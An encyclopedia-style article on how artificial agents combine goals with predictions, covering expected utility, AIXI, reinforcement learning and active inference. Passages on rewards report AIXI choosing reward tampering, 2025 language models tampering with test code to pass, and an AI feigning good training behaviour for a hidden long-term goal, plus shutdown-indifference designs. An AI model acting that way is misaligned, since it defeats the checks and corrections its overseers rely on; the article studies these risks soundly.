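# Goals and predictive models as the basis of artificial agents' decisions

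## Predictions, actions and objectives

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Examples include chess programs, delivery drones, and language models that search the web and book flights. An agent must decide which of the available actions to take, and it usually also has some way to predict, which means assigning probabilities to things that may happen. How to combine prediction and decision is an old problem in economics and the philosophy of action. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI) because designers can choose whether a machine only predicts, acts on its predictions, or does both in a single process.

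An agent's goal and its predictive model can each be wrong even when the other is right. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If its goal is to deliver the pizza but its map labels a highway as the customer's address, it will leave the pizza on the highway.

### The parts of an agent

According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, an agent's decision depends on what it can do, what it believes and observes, and what it prefers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a safety-focused research plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers, characterizes agents by nearly the same list: affordances (the ability to act in the world), intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge) and goal-directedness. In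 principle, these can be separated. A weather service, for example, has knowledge about rain but no preference about where it falls.

An agent's knowledge relevant to acting takes the form of a world-model. In Levine's version, the world is always in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation, a partial and noisy sign of the state, and then acts. The world moves to a new state that depends on the old one, the action and chance. The agent's world-model describes how likely each observation is in each state (dark clouds when rain is on the way) and how states follow from earlier states and actions (a walk in the rain without an umbrella ends with wet clothes). The model may be wrong, as the drone's map shows.

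A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action from the history so far. Carrying an umbrella is an action, while carrying it whenever the chance of rain is above one in five is a policy. A world-model gives one probability of getting wet with the umbrella and another without it, so it cannot give a single probability until the action, or a policy for choosing it, is specified. In Levine's formalism, the probability of a whole course of events is the product of factors for the starting state, each later change of state, each observation and each action. The policy supplies the action factors, and the world-model supplies the rest.

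An agent's goal, or objective, is whatever in the agent ranks outcomes or marks some of them as the ones to bring about. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, distinguishes achievement goals, which must hold at the end (Sam has his coffee), from maintenance goals, which must hold throughout (the robot makes no mess on the way). Such all-or-nothing goals work badly when the agent is unsure what its actions will do. In the textbook's example, an agent whose only goal is to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, walk on a pavement or even go down to the ground floor, since each of these raises the probability a little. To behave sensibly, it needs a measure of how bad a small risk is compared with a missed appointment. A utility function provides this by giving each outcome a number, and the agent's goal is then to make that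 number as large as possible on average.

### Plain forecasts and conditional ones

"It will rain" is a plain forecast, while "If I leave the umbrella at home, I will get wet" is a forecast conditional on an action. Every decision needs some conditional forecasts, and some are harder to obtain than others. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two officials. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance; the other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. An action can change a person's payoff directly, by an amount that depends on the weather, or indirectly, by changing the weather. An umbrella has only the direct effect, so a plain forecast and common knowledge about umbrellas are enough for the second official. A rain dance would have to work by changing the weather, so the first official needs to know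 how the dance would affect the rain, which cannot be learned from even a very good plain forecast.

An agent can reason badly if it misjudges whether its actions affect the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He treats his probability of passing as fixed, when studying raises it. Philosophers disagree about whether a forecast of what will happen if an agent acts should reflect only what the act would cause, or also what it would be evidence for. The two readings agree when the choice is whether to take an umbrella, but they differ in cases where, for example, someone has already predicted the act and arranged the rewards accordingly.

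### Expected utility

The standard way to combine conditional forecasts with a utility function is a weighted average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action A, in slightly different notation, as

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o if A) is the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent takes A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Expected utility theory recommends the action for which the sum is highest.

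Suppose rain has probability 0.3. Carrying an umbrella keeps its owner dry but is a nuisance that lowers utility by 2, rain or shine. Getting wet would lower Anna's utility by 10, because she is wearing a wool suit, and Ben's by 5, because he is in an old jacket. If Anna leaves the umbrella at home, her expected utility is 0.3 × (−10) = −3, worse than the −2 of carrying it. Ben's is 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5, better than −2. So Anna should carry an umbrella and Ben should not, though both accept the same forecast. If the probability of rain drops to 0.1, Anna should leave hers at home too.

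| Person | Probability of rain | Carry | Leave | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3 | −2 | −3 | carry |
| Ben | 0.3 | −2 | −1.5 | leave |
| Anna | 0.1 | −2 | −1 | leave |

A forecast or a goal alone doesn't determine an action. Anna and Ben have the same forecast but should act differently because their goals differ, and the right action for Anna changes with the weather even though her goals stay the same.

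Meteorologists call this calculation the cost-loss model. If protection costs C and unprotected exposure to the event costs L, then at probability q the expected loss from doing nothing is qL, and protection is worthwhile when q exceeds C/L. This threshold is 0.2 for Anna and 0.4 for Ben. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, stresses that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's ratio. He collects published estimates that vary widely, including about 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At a 10 percent chance of the weather each fears, the raisin grower should therefore cover the crop, while the road crew should not grit. Richardson also shows what users lose when a forecaster gives them only a yes or no, which in effect applies somebody else's threshold to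 the probability. For rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, a single yes/no forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40 percent of the value of perfect foresight, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it.

The relative gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them would not change any recommendation, but changing the relative gaps can. A designer who specifies only the order of outcomes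 has therefore not specified what a machine should do under uncertainty.

Predictions alone also do not settle decisions with more at stake. Kleinberg and colleagues took records of 98,090 patients who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that covers the elderly, and trained a statistical model to predict who would die between one and twelve months after the operation. They counted surgery on those patients as futile because recovery takes months. They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to eligible patients at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect 158 million dollars a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived. The model estimates the risk of death, but whether the exchange is good depends on how much a futile operation counts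 against a delayed one. More accurate predictions would reduce the number of hard cases without settling how to weigh the two harms.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers call the difference between Anna's forecast and her wish to stay dry a difference in direction of fit. They usually explain it with a story from Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective's list does not match the basket, the list is wrong, whereas if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he bought. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, describes the detective as fixing a mismatch by changing his list and the shopper as fixing it by changing the contents of the basket.

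Beliefs are like the detective's list, because a belief that doesn't match the world is wrong and should be changed. Goals are like the shopper's list. An agent meets a goal by changing the world, and failing to meet it does not make the goal false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the difference in terms of success: beliefs are true or false, and desires are satisfied or unsatisfied. Expectations, like beliefs, can be wrong. One wet day does not refute a forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.1, but the forecaster is at fault if, over many days with that forecast, it rains on far more than a tenth of them. If Anna gets wet, that is no evidence against her preference for staying dry.

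The wording of a statement does not always show whether it reports an expectation or announces an intention; "I am going to buy butter" can do either. Anscombe used "prediction" broadly enough to cover both, and distinguished them by whether the speaker would justify the statement with evidence, as for an expectation, or with a reason for acting, as for an intention. Direction of fit may only illustrate belief and desire, rather than define them. Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that attempts to make the metaphor exact either presuppose the notion of belief or misclassify ordinary beliefs and desires.

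### Surprise and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory measure how wrong a forecast is. One is the surprise of an event, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer had given it. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An event that the observer was certain of carries no surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one that the observer had ruled out carries infinitely many.

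Now take a town where it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/4 every morning. On wet days her surprise is 2 bits. On dry days, to which she gave 3/4, it is about 0.415 bits. Her average is about 1.208 bits a day. Somebody who knew the true frequency would average exactly 1 bit, since nobody can foresee which days will be wet from the frequency alone. The difference, about 0.208 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the mean excess surprise from expecting one distribution when another is the true one. If r is the true distribution and s the expected one, the formula is

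KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) × log [r(z) / s(z)]

with the sum over all possible events z. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on which distribution is the true one. In a town where rain falls on a quarter of days and the forecaster gives it 1/2, the divergence is about 0.189 bits.

Base models are language models that developers train only to predict the next piece of text, using exactly this calculation. Training lowers the model's average surprisal on human writing, which, as Levine explains, equals the KL divergence between human writing and the model's predictions plus a constant that the model cannot affect. The calculation penalises bad predictions of text but has no term for whether a piece of text would be good to bring about.

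### Where the question arose

Economists came to the problem first. *Expected Comparative Utility Theory*, which proposes a rival to expected utility theory, dates the dominance of expected utility theory from the eighteenth century and Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper. In the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage based the theory on axioms about preference. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, started from machines that steer by feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a target and acts to reduce the difference, so sensing and goal are parts of one loop. Neuroscientists began with perception, which many of them model as the brain's prediction of its own sensory input, and some then extended the model to movement. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that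 grew up largely among people worried about advanced AI, study what goals, beliefs and decisions would be in an idealised agent, however it is built.

This work has produced three views of how prediction and decision are related. In the view common in economics and game theory, an agent predicts what would follow from each policy available to it, then uses its goals to choose the one with the highest expected utility. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) applies to learning, treats action as a kind of prediction. In this theory, an organism reduces a single quantity based on surprise, either by changing its beliefs to fit its observations or by changing the world, and its goals are expressed as a probability distribution over observations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues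 (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that an AI can predict agents, actions and their consequences without selecting its outputs to achieve any goal, which would leave the decisions to others.

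## The view that goals decide and predictions inform

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that people can reason about causes and find that they have chosen poor means of satisfying a desire, but cannot reason their way to the conclusion that the desire itself is mistaken. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, describes how expected utility theory can make this idea exact. Anna, deciding whether to take her umbrella, does not know which action will lead to the outcome she wants most, because that depends on the weather. The theory adds the substantive claim that she should take the means that serve her ends best on average, using the probabilities she assigns. Her goal sets the standard for a good decision, and her forecast matters only because it affects which action meets that standard.

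### Utilities from choices

Few people could say whether a soaking is four or five times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that they don't have to, because anyone can work out a consistent chooser's utilities from her choices between lotteries. A lottery here is a probability distribution over a fixed set of outcomes, such as a 30 percent chance of a soaking and a 70 percent chance of staying dry with free hands. The theorem, which Levine states for a finite set of outcomes, has four axioms about an agent's preferences:

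- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N. This rules out cycles.
- Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a strict preference.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

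If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u giving each outcome ω a number, such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω)

where L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The agent therefore behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of u, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

Anna's preferences show how to construct the function. Her best outcome, being dry with free hands, has a utility of 1, and her worst, being wet, has a utility of 0. She is then offered a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery between those two outcomes. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability of the best outcome, and that probability is the utility of carrying the umbrella. It is 0.6 for Ben and 0.8 for Anna, because she will accept a risk of up to 0.2 of getting wet to have her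 hands free.

Independence then lets us replace any outcome in a lottery with its equivalent. An even chance of carrying the umbrella or having free hands is as good to Anna as a 0.9 chance of the best outcome, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Every lottery reduces this way to a single probability of the best outcome, and Anna prefers the lottery with the higher probability.

This powerful result doesn't quite establish that goals decide. Buchak points out that the instruction to maximise expected utility can mean either "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. On this weaker reading, utility may only summarise the agent's choices, in which case it can't explain them. The classical view needs the stronger claim that something in the agent ranks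 outcomes and that the agent chooses because of that ranking. Engineers can make this true of a machine by writing the ranking into its program, but it may or may not be true of a machine that has learned its behaviour.

### Why an agent should obey the axioms

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can sell it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent then has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades.

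Philosophers and AI researchers use the pump for different purposes. Buchak explains that for philosophers, the lost money is only a symptom of inconsistency. The agent accepts each trade but would reject the three as a package, so it values the same thing differently under different descriptions. Levine gives a reason based on selection: agents with exploitable preferences lose resources, so competition may over time leave agents that we can model well as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. This applies only if a trader finds the cycle, since otherwise the agent loses nothing. Buchak also reports a 1988 argument by Peter Hammond that does not involve a trader. Hammond argued that anyone who values acts only for their consequences, and who follows some plausible principles when choosing in several steps, must satisfy the main axioms.

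### AIXI

The clearest example of an artificial agent on the classical plan is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. At each step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. This continues until a final step m. AIXI chooses its action by the formula

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

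The parentheses show what each maximum or sum ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that maximizes the whole expression to its right.

The last sum, Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)), is the predictive part of the formula. It includes every computer program q that would output the whole series of observations and rewards in question when given the agent's actions. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. Programs that don't reproduce AIXI's past observations and rewards are excluded. Ray Solomonoff devised this method of prediction in the 1960s, and it is universal in that it covers every environment a computer could simulate.

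The rest of the formula chooses the action. The bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now on, which is the goal. The sums over observations and rewards average this total across possible futures, and the maximisations pick the actions. The sums and maximisations alternate because AIXI can base each later action on what it has seen by then. AIXI's own actions are inputs to the programs, so the predictor gives them no probability. It forecasts what would follow each action, and the maximisation determines which action AIXI takes.

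Suppose, as a toy example, that only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. The agent has one action left. Under the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. Under the longer one, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 5. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 1.0 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, although it will probably get nothing. If we replace the total reward in the bracket with its negative, so that the agent tries to get as little reward as possible, the two programs keep their probabilities but the agent pulls the left lever.

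A designer can therefore change AIXI's goal without changing its predictions. The rewards are among the things the programs predict, and the formula maximises their total regardless of what the designers meant to encourage by sending them. If AIXI predicts that tampering with the source of the rewards would produce a higher total than doing the intended task, the formula selects tampering. The predictions are accurate and the maximisation is correct in that case, so the fault lies in the goal the designers wrote.

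### What a prediction is worth

If predictions matter only through the choices they improve, a prediction's value should be measurable in units of utility. Without further information, Anna carries her umbrella and expects a utility of −2. With a perfect forecast, she carries it only on the 30 percent of days when rain is predicted, for a utility of −2, and leaves it at home on the others, for a utility of 0. Her expected utility rises to 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, so the forecast is worth 1.4 to her. Ben would otherwise leave his umbrella at home and expect −1.5. The forecast also raises his expected utility to −0.6, so it is worth 0.9 to him.

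Most forecasts are imperfect. For example, a forecast might put the chance of rain at 25 percent on three days out of four and at 45 percent on the fourth, an average of 30 percent. Both figures are above Anna's threshold of 20 percent, so she carries her umbrella either way and the forecast has no value to her. Ben's threshold of 40 percent lies between them, so he carries his umbrella only on the 45 percent days, when his loss from carrying it is 2 and his expected loss from going without is 2.25. The forecast therefore reduces his expected loss by 0.25 on one day in four, an average gain of 0.0625 per day.

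| Forecast | Information about rain | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.88 bits | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 25 or 45 percent | 0.025 bits | 0 | 0.0625 |

The second column gives the average reduction in uncertainty, which is the same for both of them. The value of that reduction depends on their goals, and it can be zero even when the forecast contains information. This also explains why some users in Richardson's study of yes/no forecasts gained nothing from them.

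The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then maximises. If s stands for what the agent might learn, and EU(A given s) for the expected utility of action A after learning it, then

Σ P(s) × max EU(A given s) ≥ max Σ P(s) × EU(A given s)

where each maximum is over the available actions. On the left, the agent learns s and then picks the best action for that case. On the right, it must pick one action for all cases, which is its position if it doesn't look. An agent that looks can still take that same action whatever it learns, so looking cannot leave it worse off on average. The proof assumes that looking costs nothing and doesn't itself alter the outcomes. Anna would be wrong to consult even a perfect forecast if it cost her more than 1.4.

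An agent that violates the axioms may have reason to refuse free information. Buchak cites Peter Wakker's (1988) argument for this, and a familiar pattern of choice illustrates it. Suppose Carl prefers a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair, each mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing.

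Now suppose that Carl has a 25 percent chance of winning a preliminary draw, and that only winners get the sure 3,000 or the gamble on 4,000. If he has to choose before he knows the result, he takes the gamble, which gives him a 20 percent chance of 4,000 overall. If he hears first that he has won, he takes the sure 3,000. Before the draw, that amounts to a 25 percent chance of 3,000, which he likes less than the gamble. He therefore has a reason not to hear the result until he has chosen.

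Carl could avoid the problem by making a plan before the draw and sticking to it, even when he would rather take the sure money. His case counts against violating independence only if agents must choose afresh at every step.

### Two kinds of cognitive work

On the classical view, prediction and choice are separate jobs even when one machine does both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in an online discussion in December 2025 that prediction and planning "remain incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He had described getting himself out of bed by placing an image of getting up into his pending motor plan, and a reader asked whether active inference, which treats acting as a form of predicting, had inspired the technique. Yudkowsky replied that the technique was older. He compared the equations that add prediction and planning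 together to a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and founding year.

He accepted that human brains mix the two, but saw this as an accident of evolution rather than a design for engineers to copy. He explained that evolution produces poor designs and reuses whatever is available, so some brain processes use a piece of predictive machinery to send a control signal. He compared this to metabolism, in which the body uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product, as a signalling molecule.

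If he is right, we can learn little about how artificial agents have to work from evidence that brains use predictions to move the body. But the same explanation would fit almost any mixture that neuroscientists found, so it can't show that the mixture is an accident rather than a good design. AIXI supports his position better than the analogies do, because we can change the goal in its formula without changing the predictor. AIXI has unlimited computing power, though, and others in the discussion replied that an agent with too many possible plans to examine one by one may have to predict parts of its own plan while it is still choosing the rest.

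### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has criticised how AI researchers use these arguments. He points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that agents who satisfy its axioms behave like utility maximisers, but contains no claim about exploitation. Anyone who claims that other agents will lose out therefore needs a further argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

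Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. If she were indifferent, adding ten dollars to the seaside holiday would make her prefer it. If the two are so different that she cannot rank them, she may still have no preference after the ten dollars is added. This seems to make her exploitable. Starting with the seaside holiday and ten dollars, she could swap both for the mountains, then swap the mountains for the seaside holiday alone, because she doesn't prefer what she gives up at either step. She would end up ten dollars poorer.

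Thornley answers that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the seaside with ten dollars, she will refuse the seaside without it. The policy makes her choices depend partly on what she turned down earlier, which is a drawback only to someone who thinks the past shouldn't matter in this way. Defenders of completeness can reply that after the first swap she acts as though she ranked the mountains above the plain seaside holiday, so a long series of offers could leave her behaving much like an agent with complete preferences. How closely she comes to resemble such an agent depends on which offers she gets, and the resemblance does not show that she must have started with a complete ranking.

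Thornley's argument matters for design because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to make agents safer. An agent with no preference between earlier and later shutdown would have no reason to spend resources on preventing it. If every capable agent had to have complete preferences, nobody could build a capable agent with this gap in its preferences.

The criticism weakens the claim that a capable agent must have a single utility function, but it leaves the division between goals and predictions in place. The traveller still uses her preferences to rule out some options and her forecasts to judge what each holiday would be like. When her preferences don't rank the remaining options, she has to choose some other way, such as by habit or by tossing a coin, and better predictions may not help.

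Another worry is that utility theory fits too many kinds of behaviour. An observer could explain the fruit trader's cycle by saying that the agent values an apple acquired after a banana more than one acquired at the start. With enough such distinctions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Buchak warns that if we interpret people so generously that they can never violate expected utility theory, our interpretations become uninformative. The theory can rule out some behaviour only if we limit in advance which differences between outcomes an agent may care about.

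### Limits of computation

Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. Even with a small, known world-model, the computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations faces four branches at each step, so it must consider about a million possible histories to look ten steps ahead and about a trillion to look twenty steps ahead. It must also update its beliefs exactly after each observation, which requires summing over every state the world might be in.

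No computer can evaluate the last sum in AIXI exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a given length and running time, but the computation it requires doubles with each extra bit of length allowed.

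A defender of the classical view can answer that expected utility is a standard for judging decisions and need not be the procedure for making them. A chess program does not examine every continuation to the end of the game, but we can still say that a move is better if it makes a win more likely. Approximations can also keep the two parts separate. In 2011 Joel Veness and his co-workers, including Hutter, built a rough approximation to AIXI that learned to play several small games, among them a simplified version of Pac-Man. They replaced the sum over all programs with a predictor that covers a much narrower class of environments, and the full maximisation with a search that samples possible futures at random.

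An agent with limited time has to choose which predictions to make, and its goal should guide that choice, since effort spent on a forecast that cannot change the decision is wasted. But estimating a forecast's value before making it also takes computation, so real agents need shortcuts. According to Levine, one shortcut is to value information directly, one step ahead, instead of working out what it will be worth to later decisions. Active inference does this, whereas a classical agent values information only for its use in making decisions.

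### Rewards and learned goals

In reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, engineers express the goal as a reward, a number that scores what the agent does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) identifies the field's theory of goals as the "reward hypothesis", roughly the idea that any goal amounts to maximising total reward. The paper traces the hypothesis's assumptions to economic theory and favours an account based on living things, in which rewards arise from an organism's need to keep variables such as its temperature within survivable limits. On either account, a reward specifies what the engineers or evolution selected for, which may not be the trained agent's own goal.

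AIXI pursues reward because it picks each action using a formula that includes the sum of rewards. By contrast, in a common form of reinforcement learning, a training program lets a neural network act, records the reward, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely. The network may never receive the reward as an input. When training ends, the adjustments stop and the network keeps the tendencies they produced. Those tendencies might amount to seeking reward, but the training procedure does not guarantee it.

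Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, and that systems trained in realistic settings would mostly pursue other things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example. The designers of a game-playing agent rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. During training the two goals produced the same behaviour and so earned the same reward.

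More goals become indistinguishable in this way as systems become more capable. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, sets out three rival hypotheses about what training will produce. A powerful AI might pursue reward for its own sake. It might have a collection of habits and drives shaped by reward, each active in its own context. Or it might have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The essay points out that each hypothesis is supported by the fact that an AI of that kind would score well in training. An AI with an unrelated long-term goal could do so if it predicted that a high score now would help it achieve that goal later. Its good behaviour would then depend on that prediction, and could end if the prediction changed.

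Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes is most likely. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and leads to high reward without unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But according to the essay, the same two properties also make several similar goals plausible.

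In 2025, language models trained on programming tasks sometimes earned high scores by cheating, for example by tampering with the code that tested their work. Many people thought this counted against Turner's view. Turner replied that the models were exploiting flaws in how engineers specified the task, which is not the same as pursuing the reward signal. A model may have learned to make tests pass by any available means without having a goal about the number that the training program records. The distinction is sound, but a system that will do anything to pass a test could be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that seeks reward.

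Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by varying what a system believes. Højmark and colleagues propose to measure reward-seeking by instilling contrasting beliefs in a model. A system that chooses actions for the reward it expects should act differently once it believes that something else earns the reward, just as Anna leaves her umbrella at home when the forecast improves, though her goal has not changed. The new belief gives a system no reason to change if it is only following a habit formed by past rewards.

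A positive result would not show how the system works inside. Redwood Research defines a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours actions the AI believes will lead to high reward. This is the classical combination of a goal with a conditional forecast. Redwood offers it only as a model of the relation between an AI's inputs and outputs, and does not claim that the AI contains separate mechanisms for motivation and belief.

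## The view that acting is a form of predicting

Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed active inference from the idea that the brain predicts its own sensory input and uses the errors to correct its picture of the world. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explained how this idea extends from perception to action in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose Kulveit predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but his hand is empty. He could remove the error by correcting the prediction, or by picking up the cup and making the prediction true.

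According to Kulveit, most neuroscientists now accept the claim about perception, but the claim about action is still controversial. He compares active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when there were several versions and people weren't sure which were equivalent. Active inference also has several formulas for choosing actions, and they sometimes lead to different choices.

Levine sets the theory beside the classical view. Both kinds of agent have a world-model, a belief about the hidden state of the world, and a policy. They differ in three places:

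| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a utility function u over courses of events | a goal distribution g over observations |
| Belief | the exact answer by the rules of probability | the best approximation the agent can represent |
| Choice of policy | highest expected utility | low expected free energy |

### Fitting a belief to the world

An exact update is usually too expensive, so the active predictor considers only a limited family of beliefs and adopts the one with the lowest variational free energy. For an observation x and a candidate belief q about the hidden state z, this is

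F(q, x) = Σ q(z) × log [q(z) / p(x, z)]

where p(x, z) is the probability that the agent gave, before looking, to the state z and the observation x occurring together. The same quantity can be written as

F(q, x) = KL(q‖p(z given x)) − log p(x)

The last part, −log p(x), is the agent's surprise at what it saw, which changing the belief can't affect once the observation is made. The KL divergence measures how far the candidate belief is from the exact answer. Lowering the free energy therefore brings the belief closer to the exact answer, and the free energy can never fall below the surprise. The first formula doesn't contain p(x), so the agent can compute the free energy without the computationally demanding sum over all states.

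For example, Anna gives rain a probability of 0.3 when she wakes up. She then sees dark clouds, which she expects on 80 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry ones. The exact probability of rain given the clouds is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. But suppose she can hold only three beliefs about rain: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their free energies, calculated with natural logarithms, are 1.59, 1.00 and 1.16 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so she settles on 0.5, which has the lowest. The exact belief would have a free energy of 0.97 nats, which is her surprise at the clouds.

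If the family includes every possible belief, the method gives the same answer as the classical method. Up to this point, the active predictor has no goal and is equivalent to the forecasting part of a utility maximiser, but uses less computation.

### Writing a goal as a distribution

The goal distribution g gives a probability to each observation, according to how much the agent would like to receive it. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. The agent scores a policy π by its expected free energy,

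G(π) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

where both sums run over future time steps and lower scores are better. E[−log g(x)] is the expected surprise: the agent predicts what it would observe under the policy, then works out how surprising those observations would be to someone who expected g. I(z; x) is the expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its next observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state.

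The expected surprise is an expected utility with the sign reversed. To see this, define the utility of a course of events as

u = Σ log g(x)

with one term for each observation. The expected surprise is then −E[u], so a policy that minimises it also maximises expected utility.

A utility function can also be translated into a probability distribution. Given any bounded utility v(x) on observations, let g(x) = exp(v(x)) / C, where C is the sum of exp(v(x)) over all observations, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then log g(x) = v(x) − log C. Since log C is the same for every observation, it does not affect any choice.

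In the umbrella example, Anna's utilities were 0 for being dry with free hands, −2 for carrying the umbrella and −10 for getting wet. These become goal probabilities of about 0.881, 0.119 and 0.00004. When the probability of rain is 0.3, the expected surprise is 2.13 if she carries the umbrella and 3.13 if she leaves it at home. These values are her expected utilities of −2 and −3 with the sign reversed and 0.13 added to both.

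A utility function fits this form only if it depends solely on what the agent observes and adds up over time. The drone's owners want the customer to have the pizza, which is different from wanting the drone's camera to show a pizza on a doorstep, so their utility doesn't depend solely on the drone's observations. Someone who enjoys one coffee a day but not a second has a utility that doesn't add up over time, unless each observation includes a count of the coffees so far.

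### A direct value on information

The second term gives information a value of its own, and expected utility theory has no corresponding term. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) illustrates the term's effect with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the centre and has two moves. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, and the reward is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. A cue at another location shows which arm has the reward.

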